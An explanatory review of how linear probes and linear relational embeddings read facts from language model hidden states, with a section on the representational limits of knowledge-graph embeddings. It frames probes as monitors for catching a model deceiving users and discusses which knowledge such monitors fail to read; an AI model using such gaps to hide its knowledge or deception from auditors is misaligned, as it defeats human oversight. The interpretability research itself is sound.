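# Which kinds of model knowledge linear monitors can reliably audit

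## What linear monitors read and how relations are classified

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and reworks those lists, layer by layer, until it produces the next word. A linear monitor reads the numbers partway through. It multiplies each one by a fixed weight, adds up the results and reports a score or an answer, such as whether a statement is true or who runs a certain company. Researchers use linear monitors to study what models know. Some also want to use them to catch a model deceiving its users or to check that training has removed dangerous knowledge.

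In all of these uses, when a monitor does not detect a fact, it is unclear whether the model lacks the fact or holds it in a form the monitor cannot read.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that a model can know facts that linear methods rarely recover. When prompted, GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The researchers then tried to get the same names by applying linear maps to the model's internal representation of each company. No linear method matched the model's own answers more than 6% of the time.

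### Hidden states, layers and probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is typically several thousand numbers long. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to and including that token (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

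Each layer takes the states from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on an updated version. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the earlier layers add facts about a person to the state at that person's name. By about halfway through, the state at "Miles Davis" carries his instrument and birthplace, even if the prompt mentioned neither. After the last layer, a fixed linear map turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

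A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself untouched. For a yes/no question it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant, the bias. The probe answers yes when the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Many researchers also pass the score through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes a probability of one half, so the decision stays the same.

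A probe meant to tell French cities from others might read hidden states of only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the state at "Lyon" is (1.0, 0.5), the score is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the probe classifies Lyon as French. If the state at "Turin" is (0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.9, and the probe classifies Turin as not French. The probe classifies every state on one side of a straight line as French. In a real model, the boundary is a flat surface in a space of several thousand dimensions.

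*LUMOS* (2026) follows a typical recipe for building a linear probe. The experimenters pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, run both versions through the model, and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. They train a separate probe for each layer and keep the layer with the best AUROC on a validation set. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

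### Present, readable, used

People who write about probes often fail to distinguish three claims: that a hidden state contains a piece of information, that a linear probe can read it there, and that the model uses it.

Recovering a fact from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model learned it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different input texts lead to different hidden states in transformer language models, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those states. The states a model computes for "France" therefore always determine the word "France", and anyone with an atlas could then look up "Paris". But the capital would come from the atlas, and the model may never have learned it.

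A sufficiently powerful probe can work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's state. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a test for this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them, and subtracted the score on this control task from the score on the real one. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' success came from memorising. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also warns that if a probe can compute anything at all, a positive result may reflect the probe's power and not the representation. Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also discusses, argue instead for the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains. That seems right if the question is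 whether the information is present, but an auditor usually wants to know what the model itself has worked out, and a weak probe gives better evidence of that.

A weak probe can miss information that a model's hidden states contain. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained linear probes on the hidden states of a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones scored only 62–75%. When they relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%.

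This can happen with just two numbers. Let the first be 1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let the second be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The stone is then black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b classifies the stone as black when the weighted sum plus b is above 0. Classifying both black cases correctly requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. Classifying both white cases correctly requires w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which gives b ≤ 0, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. Multiplying the two numbers still gives the colour every time, and a linear probe for "mine" needs only the first number.

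This is why a low probe score is hard to interpret. Belinkov quotes several early probing papers that took low accuracy to mean that the model had not encoded the property, and papers still draw this inference. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines Cloe, a model made by converting an ordinary model's weights to just three possible values. A linear probe on Cloe's final layer answered 26.19% of four-way exam questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the same kind of probe on the original model reached 43.76%. The paper takes this as support for the view that the specialist knowledge is substantially absent from Cloe's representation. It also reports testing the probe on artificial data, where it scored 100% when the data encoded the answer linearly and about chance when the data held no answer. Neither test covers data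 that encodes the answer non-linearly, as in the Othello toy. Since the model's own output step is also linear, the result does suggest that this step can extract little of the knowledge from the final layer, but it doesn't show what earlier layers encode.

Whether a company's chief executive can be read linearly from GPT-J also depends on where in the model the reading is taken. When GPT-J is about to name the executive, the name must be linearly readable from the last layer at the end of the prompt, because the model's linear output map reads it there. Hernandez and colleagues could not read it linearly from the state at the company's name. For this reason, Lee and colleagues hold that a claim about linear readability means little until it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

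One way to look for information that a linear readout misses is to compare the readout's accuracy with that of a small trained non-linear network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines the difference in accuracy as the "probe gap", but its linear readout is the model's own output map, not a trained probe. A large gap might therefore mean only that the information lies along a direction the output map does not read, where a trained linear probe would have detected it.

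A linear probe can read information from a model that doesn't affect what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task with about 50 candidate answers. On trials where the model had just answered wrong, a linear probe picked the right answer 73.9% of the time. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe could tell from a partly trained model's hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, at a point in training when the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect it.

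To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter has to change the model's hidden state. One method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) swapped directions instead. They extracted a direction for each category in a hierarchy, subtracted the direction for the true category, such as "part of France", and added the direction for another, such as "part of Germany". They then checked whether the model gave the new category a higher probability than the old one. For categories of organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time, but the swap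 worked only 12% of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might use the same information along directions that the method did not extract.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear tools are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known exceptions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction captures their order. This exception is less of a problem for monitors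 than it may seem, because the circle lies in a flat plane and a linear probe with one set of weights per day can tell the seven points apart. It is less clear how the model uses the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary base-ten addition (6 + 8 = 14) and only then converts the sum to February. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekday circle behaves like seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between them. The weak form is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, so it gives little assurance that a linear monitor can audit a particular piece of knowledge.

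### Kinds of relation

Asking which knowledge a linear monitor can read requires a way to sort knowledge. The standard unit is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital city, Paris). The relation is the kind of link between the subject and the object, and its answer set contains every distinct object it can have. For "plays the instrument", the answer set is every instrument that somebody in the data plays.

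Cardinality describes how subjects and objects pair up. Real data rarely fits a class perfectly (a few countries have more than one capital), so Bordes, Usunier and colleagues classified relations by averages in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, an early paper on representing the entities in a fact database as vectors. They calculated the mean number of subjects per object and of objects per subject, and labelled each side "one" if its mean was below 1.5 and "many" otherwise. A relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject thus counts as one-to-many. The four classes were similar in size among the 1,345 relations in their sample of Freebase, a large public database of facts.

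| Cardinality | Everyday example | Share of relations in the Freebase sample |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | a country and its capital | 26.2% |
| One-to-many | a mother and her children | 22.7% |
| Many-to-one | a person and their country of birth | 28.3% |
| Many-to-many | a country and the languages spoken there | 22.8% |

A relation's class can depend on how much context one considers. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, point out that a banana can be green or yellow, so "has the colour" gives one subject two correct objects. The 1.5 cut-off is also a convention, and it puts relations with means of 1.4 and 1.6 in different classes. The mean number of subjects per object (k) is more precise than the class.

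When each subject has exactly one object, k is the number of subjects divided by the size of the answer set. For example, k is 20 for 200 people born in ten countries, and 1 for 200 companies that each have a different chief executive. If the number of subjects is fixed, shrinking the answer set raises k, so an experiment cannot vary one without the other.

Other properties concern how facts bear on one another. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, give formal definitions, writing r(x, y) for "x stands in relation r to y":

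- A relation r is symmetric if r(x, y) implies r(y, x). If Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann.
- A relation r₁ is the inverse of r₂ if r₂(x, y) implies r₁(y, x). If Ann is the parent of Carl, Carl is the child of Ann.
- A relation r₁ is composed of r₂ and r₃ if r₂(x, y) and r₃(y, z) together imply r₁(x, z). If Carl's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Dora, Carl's paternal grandmother is Dora.

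Inversion and symmetry constrain a relation's cardinality. The inverse of a many-to-one relation is one-to-many. For example, each person has one country of birth, but the inverse relation links each country to the many people born there. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so it can only be one-to-one, like marriage, or many-to-many, like "shares a border with". Comparing symmetric relations with other relations therefore also means comparing different mixes of cardinality, unless the experiment controls for cardinality.

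### Yes/no probes as relations with two answers

Most safety probes ask a yes/no question, which at first looks unlike looking up a capital city. The two differ only in the number of possible answers. A probe for several answers, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as Wh + b, has one row of weights and one bias per answer, and it reports the answer with the highest score. With just two answers, "yes" wins when

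(w_yes − w_no) · h + (b_yes − b_no) > 0

which is the single-score probe again, with w and b as the two differences. A probe for true and false statements therefore reads a relation whose subjects are statements and whose answer set is {true, false}. In a dataset of 1,000 statements, k is 500. The chief-executive relation sits at the opposite end, with nearly as many answers as companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the sheer size of the answer set may be why linear maps fail on it. A small answer set is no guarantee, however. The colour of an Othello stone has only two values, and linear probes read it badly until the experimenters changed the question.

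## How a fact is read out of a language model with a linear map

A yes/no probe chooses between two answers, but a monitor that reads out a capital city has to pick one word out of tens of thousands. If it used a separate set of weights for each word, it would need training examples of every word. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) describes a method that avoids this. It represents every concept as a vector and every relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives approximately the object's vector. In the paper's simplest example, the concepts are the digits 0 to 9 and the relations are additions that wrap round after 9. One solution spaces the digits evenly round a circle and makes "add 3" a rotation by 108 degrees, which moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees.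 After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts of this kind, the system completed all 90 correctly.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices to behave this way, whereas a language model is trained only to predict text. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether similar maps exist inside language models anyway. Work on reading facts out of a language model with a linear map began with their version of the linear relational embedding (LRE).

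### Building the map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". By a middle layer, the hidden state at "Davis" already carries facts about him. Call this state s. At the end of the prompt, the last layer holds another state, o, which the model's output step turns into "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues treat everything the model does between the two as a single function,

o = F(s, c)

where c is the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation.

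F runs through many non-linear layers. Near any one subject s₀, however, a linear map approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a short stretch of a curve:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes. Researchers can compute W directly from the model, without training a probe.

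The tangent at Miles Davis may be a poor approximation for Elton John. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed W and b for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged them. For each subject, they put the other seven examples at the start of the prompt to make the relation clear. If F is nearly linear for this relation, the eight tangents are roughly the same, and their average should work for new musicians.

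The averaged W turned out to be too flat. Going from one subject's state to another's, the model's output changed about 2.5 times as much as W predicted for athletes' sports, and about 4.3 times as much for the birthplaces it associates with names. An S-shaped curve shows how this can happen. The function tanh(s) has a slope of 0.42 at both s = −1 and s = 1, but between those points it climbs at an average rate of 0.76, so tangents at the two ends underestimate the climb by a factor of 1.8. Hernandez and colleagues corrected for this with a scaling factor β:

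LRE(s) = βWs + b

They used β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the factor can change which word comes out. In their version, which scales the bias to match, the map is the average over the example subjects sᵢ of

F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at sᵢ. The first term is the same whichever subject one asks about. With β = 1 it dominates, and the map returns much the same object for everybody. A larger β gives more weight to the second term, the only one that depends on the subject.

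The last step is to feed LRE(s) into the model's own output map, D. The highest-scoring token is the LRE's answer, which can be an object that appeared in none of the eight examples.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token:

argmax D(LRE(s)) = argmax D(F(s, c))

This score measures agreement with the model, not truth, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right. It can be too high because only the first tokens are compared. For example, the 69 universities in their data have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, because so many names begin with "University of". *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that the score can also be inflated if the model and the map both give the same default token for most subjects, since they then agree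 even though the map has extracted nothing about any particular subject.

Even an honest high score doesn't show that the model uses what the map reads. For that, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose they want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They take a guitarist, Cat Stevens, with subject state s′ and output state o′. If W describes the model well, then o′ − o = W(s′ − s), so the change needed in the subject state is

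Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the state at "Davis" and continue the model's computation from there. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Causality is the share of edits that succeed.

The exact inverse W⁻¹ works badly because some directions in the subject state barely affect W's output. Inverting W means dividing by those tiny effects, which magnifies noise. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the directions with the largest effects, 68 of them for capital cities. The result is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, written W†.

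### Results on 47 relations

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Of the relations, 26 are factual, eight are common sense (the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and seven are stereotypes (the gender the model associates with an occupation). The researchers repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples. For 48% of the relations, the LRE reproduced GPT-J's answer for a majority of subjects. Scores for individual relations ranged from almost perfect to almost nothing:

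| Relation | Distinct answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to its past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to its capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to their sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark to its country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to its headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to their mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
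| Person to their father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to its chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Some of these figures rest on few cases. The dataset has only 24 countries with their capitals, so each trial tested 16 after setting aside eight examples. But a similar pattern appears in other models. Hernandez and colleagues also ranked relations by faithfulness in two other models, and the GPT-J ranking correlated at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2-XL and at 0.71 with the ranking in LLaMA-13B. On the much newer OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

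The LRE also beat simpler linear methods in every category of relation, including adding the same vector to every subject state and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. An LRE computed from the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, did much worse than one computed from a middle layer. So the map depends on what the early layers add as well as on the subject's name.

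The matrix and the bias matter to different degrees for different relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested W alone, without the bias or scaling factor. On relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, W alone reached 90% faithfulness in GPT-J, against 95% for the full map. On their other relations, which covered facts and word meanings, it reached only 40%, against 61%. For those relations, some of the full map's faithfulness may come from a constant that shifts the output towards the right kind of answer, rather than from information about the subject.

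The linear map fails most clearly on companies' chief executives, where reading from other layers did not raise its score above 6%. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest scores tend to be those whose answers are people or companies. They guess that these sets of possible answers are too large to encode linearly at a single layer. If so, the model may use a more complicated procedure, possibly spread over several layers.

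The number of possible answers probably doesn't explain the failures on its own. Comparatives and past tenses have 57 and 76 different answers and score above 90%, while landmarks' countries, with 91, score 36%. A model can also, in principle, encode a large answer set linearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can store one-to-one relations in subject vectors whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their construction, each relation's answer has its own block of the subject vector, which a linear map can pick out. The proof doesn't show that GPT-J stores chief executives this way. The 6% ceiling also comes from maps built from eight examples, which is very little data for fitting a regression in thousands of dimensions.

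Faithfulness and causality correlated at 0.84 across relations, which suggests that more faithful maps also capture something the model uses. This figure is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to maximize it; with β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. They also chose each relation's layer and rank to make the edits succeed. When they chose them for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

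Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. For chief executives, 31% of edits worked, but the map could read only 6% of the names. Editing is arguably the easier test, because the experimenter supplies the target state o′ and the model's later layers turn the edited subject state into a word. A successful edit therefore doesn't mean a monitor could have read the fact.

Whether a linear map can read a fact also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, an athlete's sport was readable from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers drop facts about the subject in favour of predicting the next word. Consistent with this, faithfulness did not fall when they wrote prompts in which the sport was the next word after the athlete's name.

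### The attribute lens

An LRE for a relation can be applied to hidden states other than the one it was built for. Hernandez and colleagues applied LREs to hidden states throughout a prompt and decoded the results into words, a tool they call the attribute lens. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports produces "basketball" and a lens for universities produces "Princeton", though the prompt mentions neither.

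They then tested whether the lens could recover a fact while the model was stating something false. Using facts that GPT-J would normally get right, they wrote 11,891 prompts of each of two kinds. One kind states a falsehood twice (for example, that the capital of England is Oslo) and then starts the same sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J nearly always repeated the falsehood. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is "England" in this example.

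| Prompt | Readout | True object ranked first | True object in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | Model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

This is the best early evidence that a linear map can read knowledge that a model's output hides. It does not yet show that the method can detect lying, because GPT-J was copying a sentence, with no sign that it aimed to mislead, and the truth was often among its top three predictions anyway. The test also covered only facts the model was known to have. Because the lens always produces a top word, an auditor would need to know how often that word is a plausible answer when the model has none. The auditor also has to choose the relation in advance and needs an LRE that works for it.

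### Probes from inverted maps and trained probes

Inverting an LRE also gives an ordinary probe. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) applies W† to the output states for an object such as "France" to get a direction for "located in France" in the space of subject states. Across the relations tested in Llama2-7b, classifying with these directions gave the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier. The method needs a training example for every object, so the paper leaves out one-to-one relations.

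Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, dispensed with the Jacobian and trained a linear probe to imitate the model. They first gave the model a sentence together with a question, such as what tense the sentence is in, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. The probe then had to reproduce those probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence without the question. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one sentence is

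Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the model's probability for answer y and q(y) is the probe's. It is zero when the two match exactly. If the model gives "true" 90% and the probe gives it 80%, the divergence is about 0.04, and if the probe gives it 50%, about 0.37. This is a stricter test than faithfulness, which looks only at the top answer.

The test used four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences each, with questions about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's top answers agreed closely with the model's. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for fact versus opinion. The smaller Gemma-2-2B matched this for tense but reached only 0.62 for language. An LRE came close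 to the trained probe only for truth. The comparison is uneven because each LRE used five examples and a different prompt, while the probe learned from thousands of sentences. It still shows that a relation can be linearly readable when an LRE fails to read it. Each question has at most 20 possible answers, so these results don't show whether a probe could read out the names of chief executives.

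Language and tense were readable from early layers, while truth and opinion were most readable in middle layers. Rewording the truth question to ask for "valid" or "yes" instead of "true" made almost no difference in Llama. In Gemma, it changed the scores noticeably in early layers and much less by the middle layers.

On the fact-or-opinion task, Llama had an F1 score of 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the score from always giving the most common answer. The probe still predicted Llama's answers well, including the wrong ones. It is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model believes, but misleading to one who treats its output as fact. Gemma gave nearly the same answer probabilities for every sentence, so a probe could match them by always predicting the same values, without using any information from the model.

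### When two models must share a linear relation

Two models can make identical predictions with different internal values. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have a given linear relation or none do, so the relation is not an accident of one model's weights.

A model's next-token probabilities depend on its last-layer state only through that state's dot product with each token's output vector. If we multiply every state by an invertible matrix M and every output vector by the transpose of M⁻¹, all the dot products stay the same, so the new model makes the same predictions. If a matrix A computes a relation in the old model, MAM⁻¹ computes it in the new one, so the relation is still linear.

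Some directions in the state may have no effect on any prediction, and two equivalent models can differ there in arbitrary, non-linear ways. The theorem therefore covers only linear relations in the directions that affect predictions. It also assumes that the two models share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions on every text, which separately trained models never quite do. It applies to last-layer states, whereas an LRE usually reads a middle layer. Within those limits, a model's predictions determine whether a relation is linear, but the theorem doesn't identify which relations are.

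## What knowledge-graph embeddings can and cannot represent

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, usually with many facts missing. *Predicting Asymmetric Transitive Relations in Knowledge Bases* (Rastogi and Van Durme, 2017) reports that 71% of the people in Freebase had no known place of birth in 2013. Researchers build models to guess the missing facts. A knowledge-graph embedding gives every entity a vector and every relation a simple operation on vectors, then scores each possible triple by how well the operation connects the subject's vector to the object's. The operations are so simple that a few lines of algebra can often show which relations a model cannot represent. An LRE is also a simple operation on vectors, so some of these limits might apply to it too.

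### Five ways to score a triple

Write s and o for the vectors of the subject and object. A higher score means a more plausible triple.

| Model | What the relation does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | Adds a vector r | −‖s + r − o‖ |
| RotatE | Rotates each coordinate | −‖s ∘ r − o‖ |
| DistMult | Weights each coordinate | Σ rᵢ sᵢ oᵢ |
| ComplEx | Weights each coordinate, using complex numbers | Re(Σ rᵢ sᵢ ōᵢ) |
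| RESCAL | Applies a full matrix M | sᵀMo |

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so TransE and RotatE score a triple by how close the transformed subject is to the object. ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.

RotatE and ComplEx use complex numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a plane. Multiplying two of them multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. In RotatE, every number in r has length 1, so multiplying by it rotates the other arrow without changing its length. In ComplEx, the bar over o reverses the sign of each angle, and Re keeps the horizontal part of the result.

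RESCAL multiplies every coordinate of the subject by every coordinate of the object and weights each product by an entry of M. DistMult keeps only the diagonal of M. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (Choudhary, Luthra and colleagues, 2021) points out that this cuts the numbers per relation from d² to d, where d is the length of the vectors. With d = 200, each relation needs 200 numbers instead of 40,000.

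RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx are bilinear models, meaning that for a fixed relation, the score is linear in the subject vector and linear in the object vector. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (Wang, Gemulla and Li, 2018) shows that a RESCAL model with vectors of length 2d + 1 can reproduce any ranking that TransE produces with vectors of length d, even though TransE doesn't look bilinear.

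### Limits under exact fit

Suppose TransE must fit every fact exactly, so that s + r = o for every true triple. If Ann is married to Bob, then Ann + r = Bob and Bob + r = Ann. Combining these equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and Ann and Bob have the same vector.

One-to-many relations cause a similar collapse. If Dora has two children, both get the vector Dora + r, so the model cannot distinguish them. Many-to-one relations give the subjects the same vector instead. For example, everyone born in France gets the vector France − r.

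RotatE can represent symmetric relations. Applying such a relation twice must return to the starting point, which happens if each coordinate turns by either 0° or 180°. Ann can then be at 30° and Bob at 210°, since a 180° turn takes each to the other. When Sun and colleagues trained RotatE on WordNet, a database of word meanings, the angles for the symmetric relation "similar to" settled at 0° and 180°. An inverse relation turns by the same angles in the opposite direction, and a composed relation turns by the sum of two angles. But each relation still maps a subject to a single point, so an exact fit forces all of a subject's objects in a one-to-many relation to coincide.

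Adding angles also means that RotatE ignores the order of relations. In an example with one-coordinate vectors, "mother" could turn a vector by 40° and "father" by 100°. If Carl is at 10°, his father is at 110° and his father's mother at 150°. His mother is at 50° and her father is also at 150°. RotatE thus gives Carl's paternal grandmother and maternal grandfather the same vector. Longer vectors don't help, because the order makes no difference in any coordinate. TransE has this problem too. *3D Rotation and Translation for Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) uses the same family example to argue for rotations in three dimensions, where the order does matter.

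Mixing multiplication with addition also makes the order of relations matter. Suppose "father" doubles a number and "mother" adds 1. If Carl is at 3, his father's mother is at 7 (3 × 2 + 1) and his mother's father is at 8 ((3 + 1) × 2). *STaR* (2022) combines the two operations by adding a relation vector to ComplEx.

DistMult cannot represent the direction of a relation, because its score is a sum of three-way products that stay the same when the subject and object are swapped. "Ann is the parent of Carl" therefore gets the same score as "Carl is the parent of Ann". The vector that fits "parent of" also fits "child of" equally well.

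In ComplEx, swapping the subject and object has the same effect as negating the relation's angles. If Ann is at 0°, Carl at 90° and "parent of" at 90°, all with length 1, then "Ann is Carl's parent" scores cos(90° + 0° − 90°) = 1 and "Carl is Ann's parent" scores cos(90° + 90° − 0°) = −1. Setting "child of" to −90° makes it the exact inverse of "parent of".

The bilinear models don't force the objects of a one-to-many relation to have the same embedding. If DistMult's weighted subject is (1, 0), the objects (1, 5) and (1, −5) both score 1, although they are far apart.

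Some relations imply others. If Paris is the capital of France, it is also located in France. *Regex Queries over Incomplete Knowledge Bases* (Adlakha, Shah and colleagues, 2020) lists this pattern, called hierarchy, among those that TransE and RotatE cannot represent. If the model fits these facts exactly, both relations must take Paris to the same point, so they have the same relation vector. The model then represents Lyon, which is also in France, as the capital too.

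Combining the tables in Sun and colleagues and Adlakha and colleagues with these derivations gives the following picture:

| Pattern | TransE | RotatE | DistMult | ComplEx | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-way relation, such as "parent of" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relation and its inverse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several objects for one subject | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
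| One relation implies another | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composed facts follow automatically | Yes, but order is lost | Yes, but order is lost | No | No | No |

The last row is about inference. ComplEx can store the fact that Dora is Carl's grandmother, but storing "Carl's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Dora" doesn't guarantee it will give the grandmother fact a high score. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a dataset of countries, where the hardest task was to work out a country's region from the subregions of its neighbours. Trained the same way, TransE reached an AUROC of 0.96, RotatE 0.95 and ComplEx 0.88. ComplEx did worse, as expected from the table, but still far better than guessing.

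### What changes with a margin or a ranking

Most training methods only require a model to score true triples higher than false ones, often by a set margin, so real models rarely have to fit facts exactly. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance Of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reexamined six published limits of TransE and found that five depend on exact fit.

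Symmetry is one of the five. Let r = (1, 0), Ann = (0, 1) and Bob = (0, −1), and suppose a triple counts as true if s + r is within 2.5 of o. Ann + r differs from Bob by (1, 2), and Bob + r differs from Ann by (1, −2), so both distances are about 2.24. The marriage therefore holds in both directions, although r isn't zero and Ann and Bob have different vectors.

With these vectors, the model also counts Ann as married to herself, because Ann + r is only 1 away from Ann. Other vectors have the same problem. If the model counts s as married to o and o as married to s, then the errors s + r − o and o + r − s are both within the limit in length. They add up to 2r, so the length of r must be within the limit too. That length is the distance from s + r to s for every entity s, so the model counts every entity as married to itself.

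TransE gives "x voted for x" the same score for every x, so it cannot distinguish election candidates who voted for themselves from those who didn't. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that TransE cannot rank some sets of facts correctly, however long its vectors are.

In practice, a better training method can matter as much as the formula. Sun and colleagues report mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1. On the Freebase sample, an earlier TransE scored 0.46. With Sun and colleagues' training method it scored 0.74, close to RotatE's 0.80. But TransE's limit on symmetry still seems to matter where symmetric relations are common. On a version of WordNet with many of them, Nayyeri and colleagues trained TransE with a loss that allows a margin, and it scored only 0.20, against 0.47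 for RotatE.

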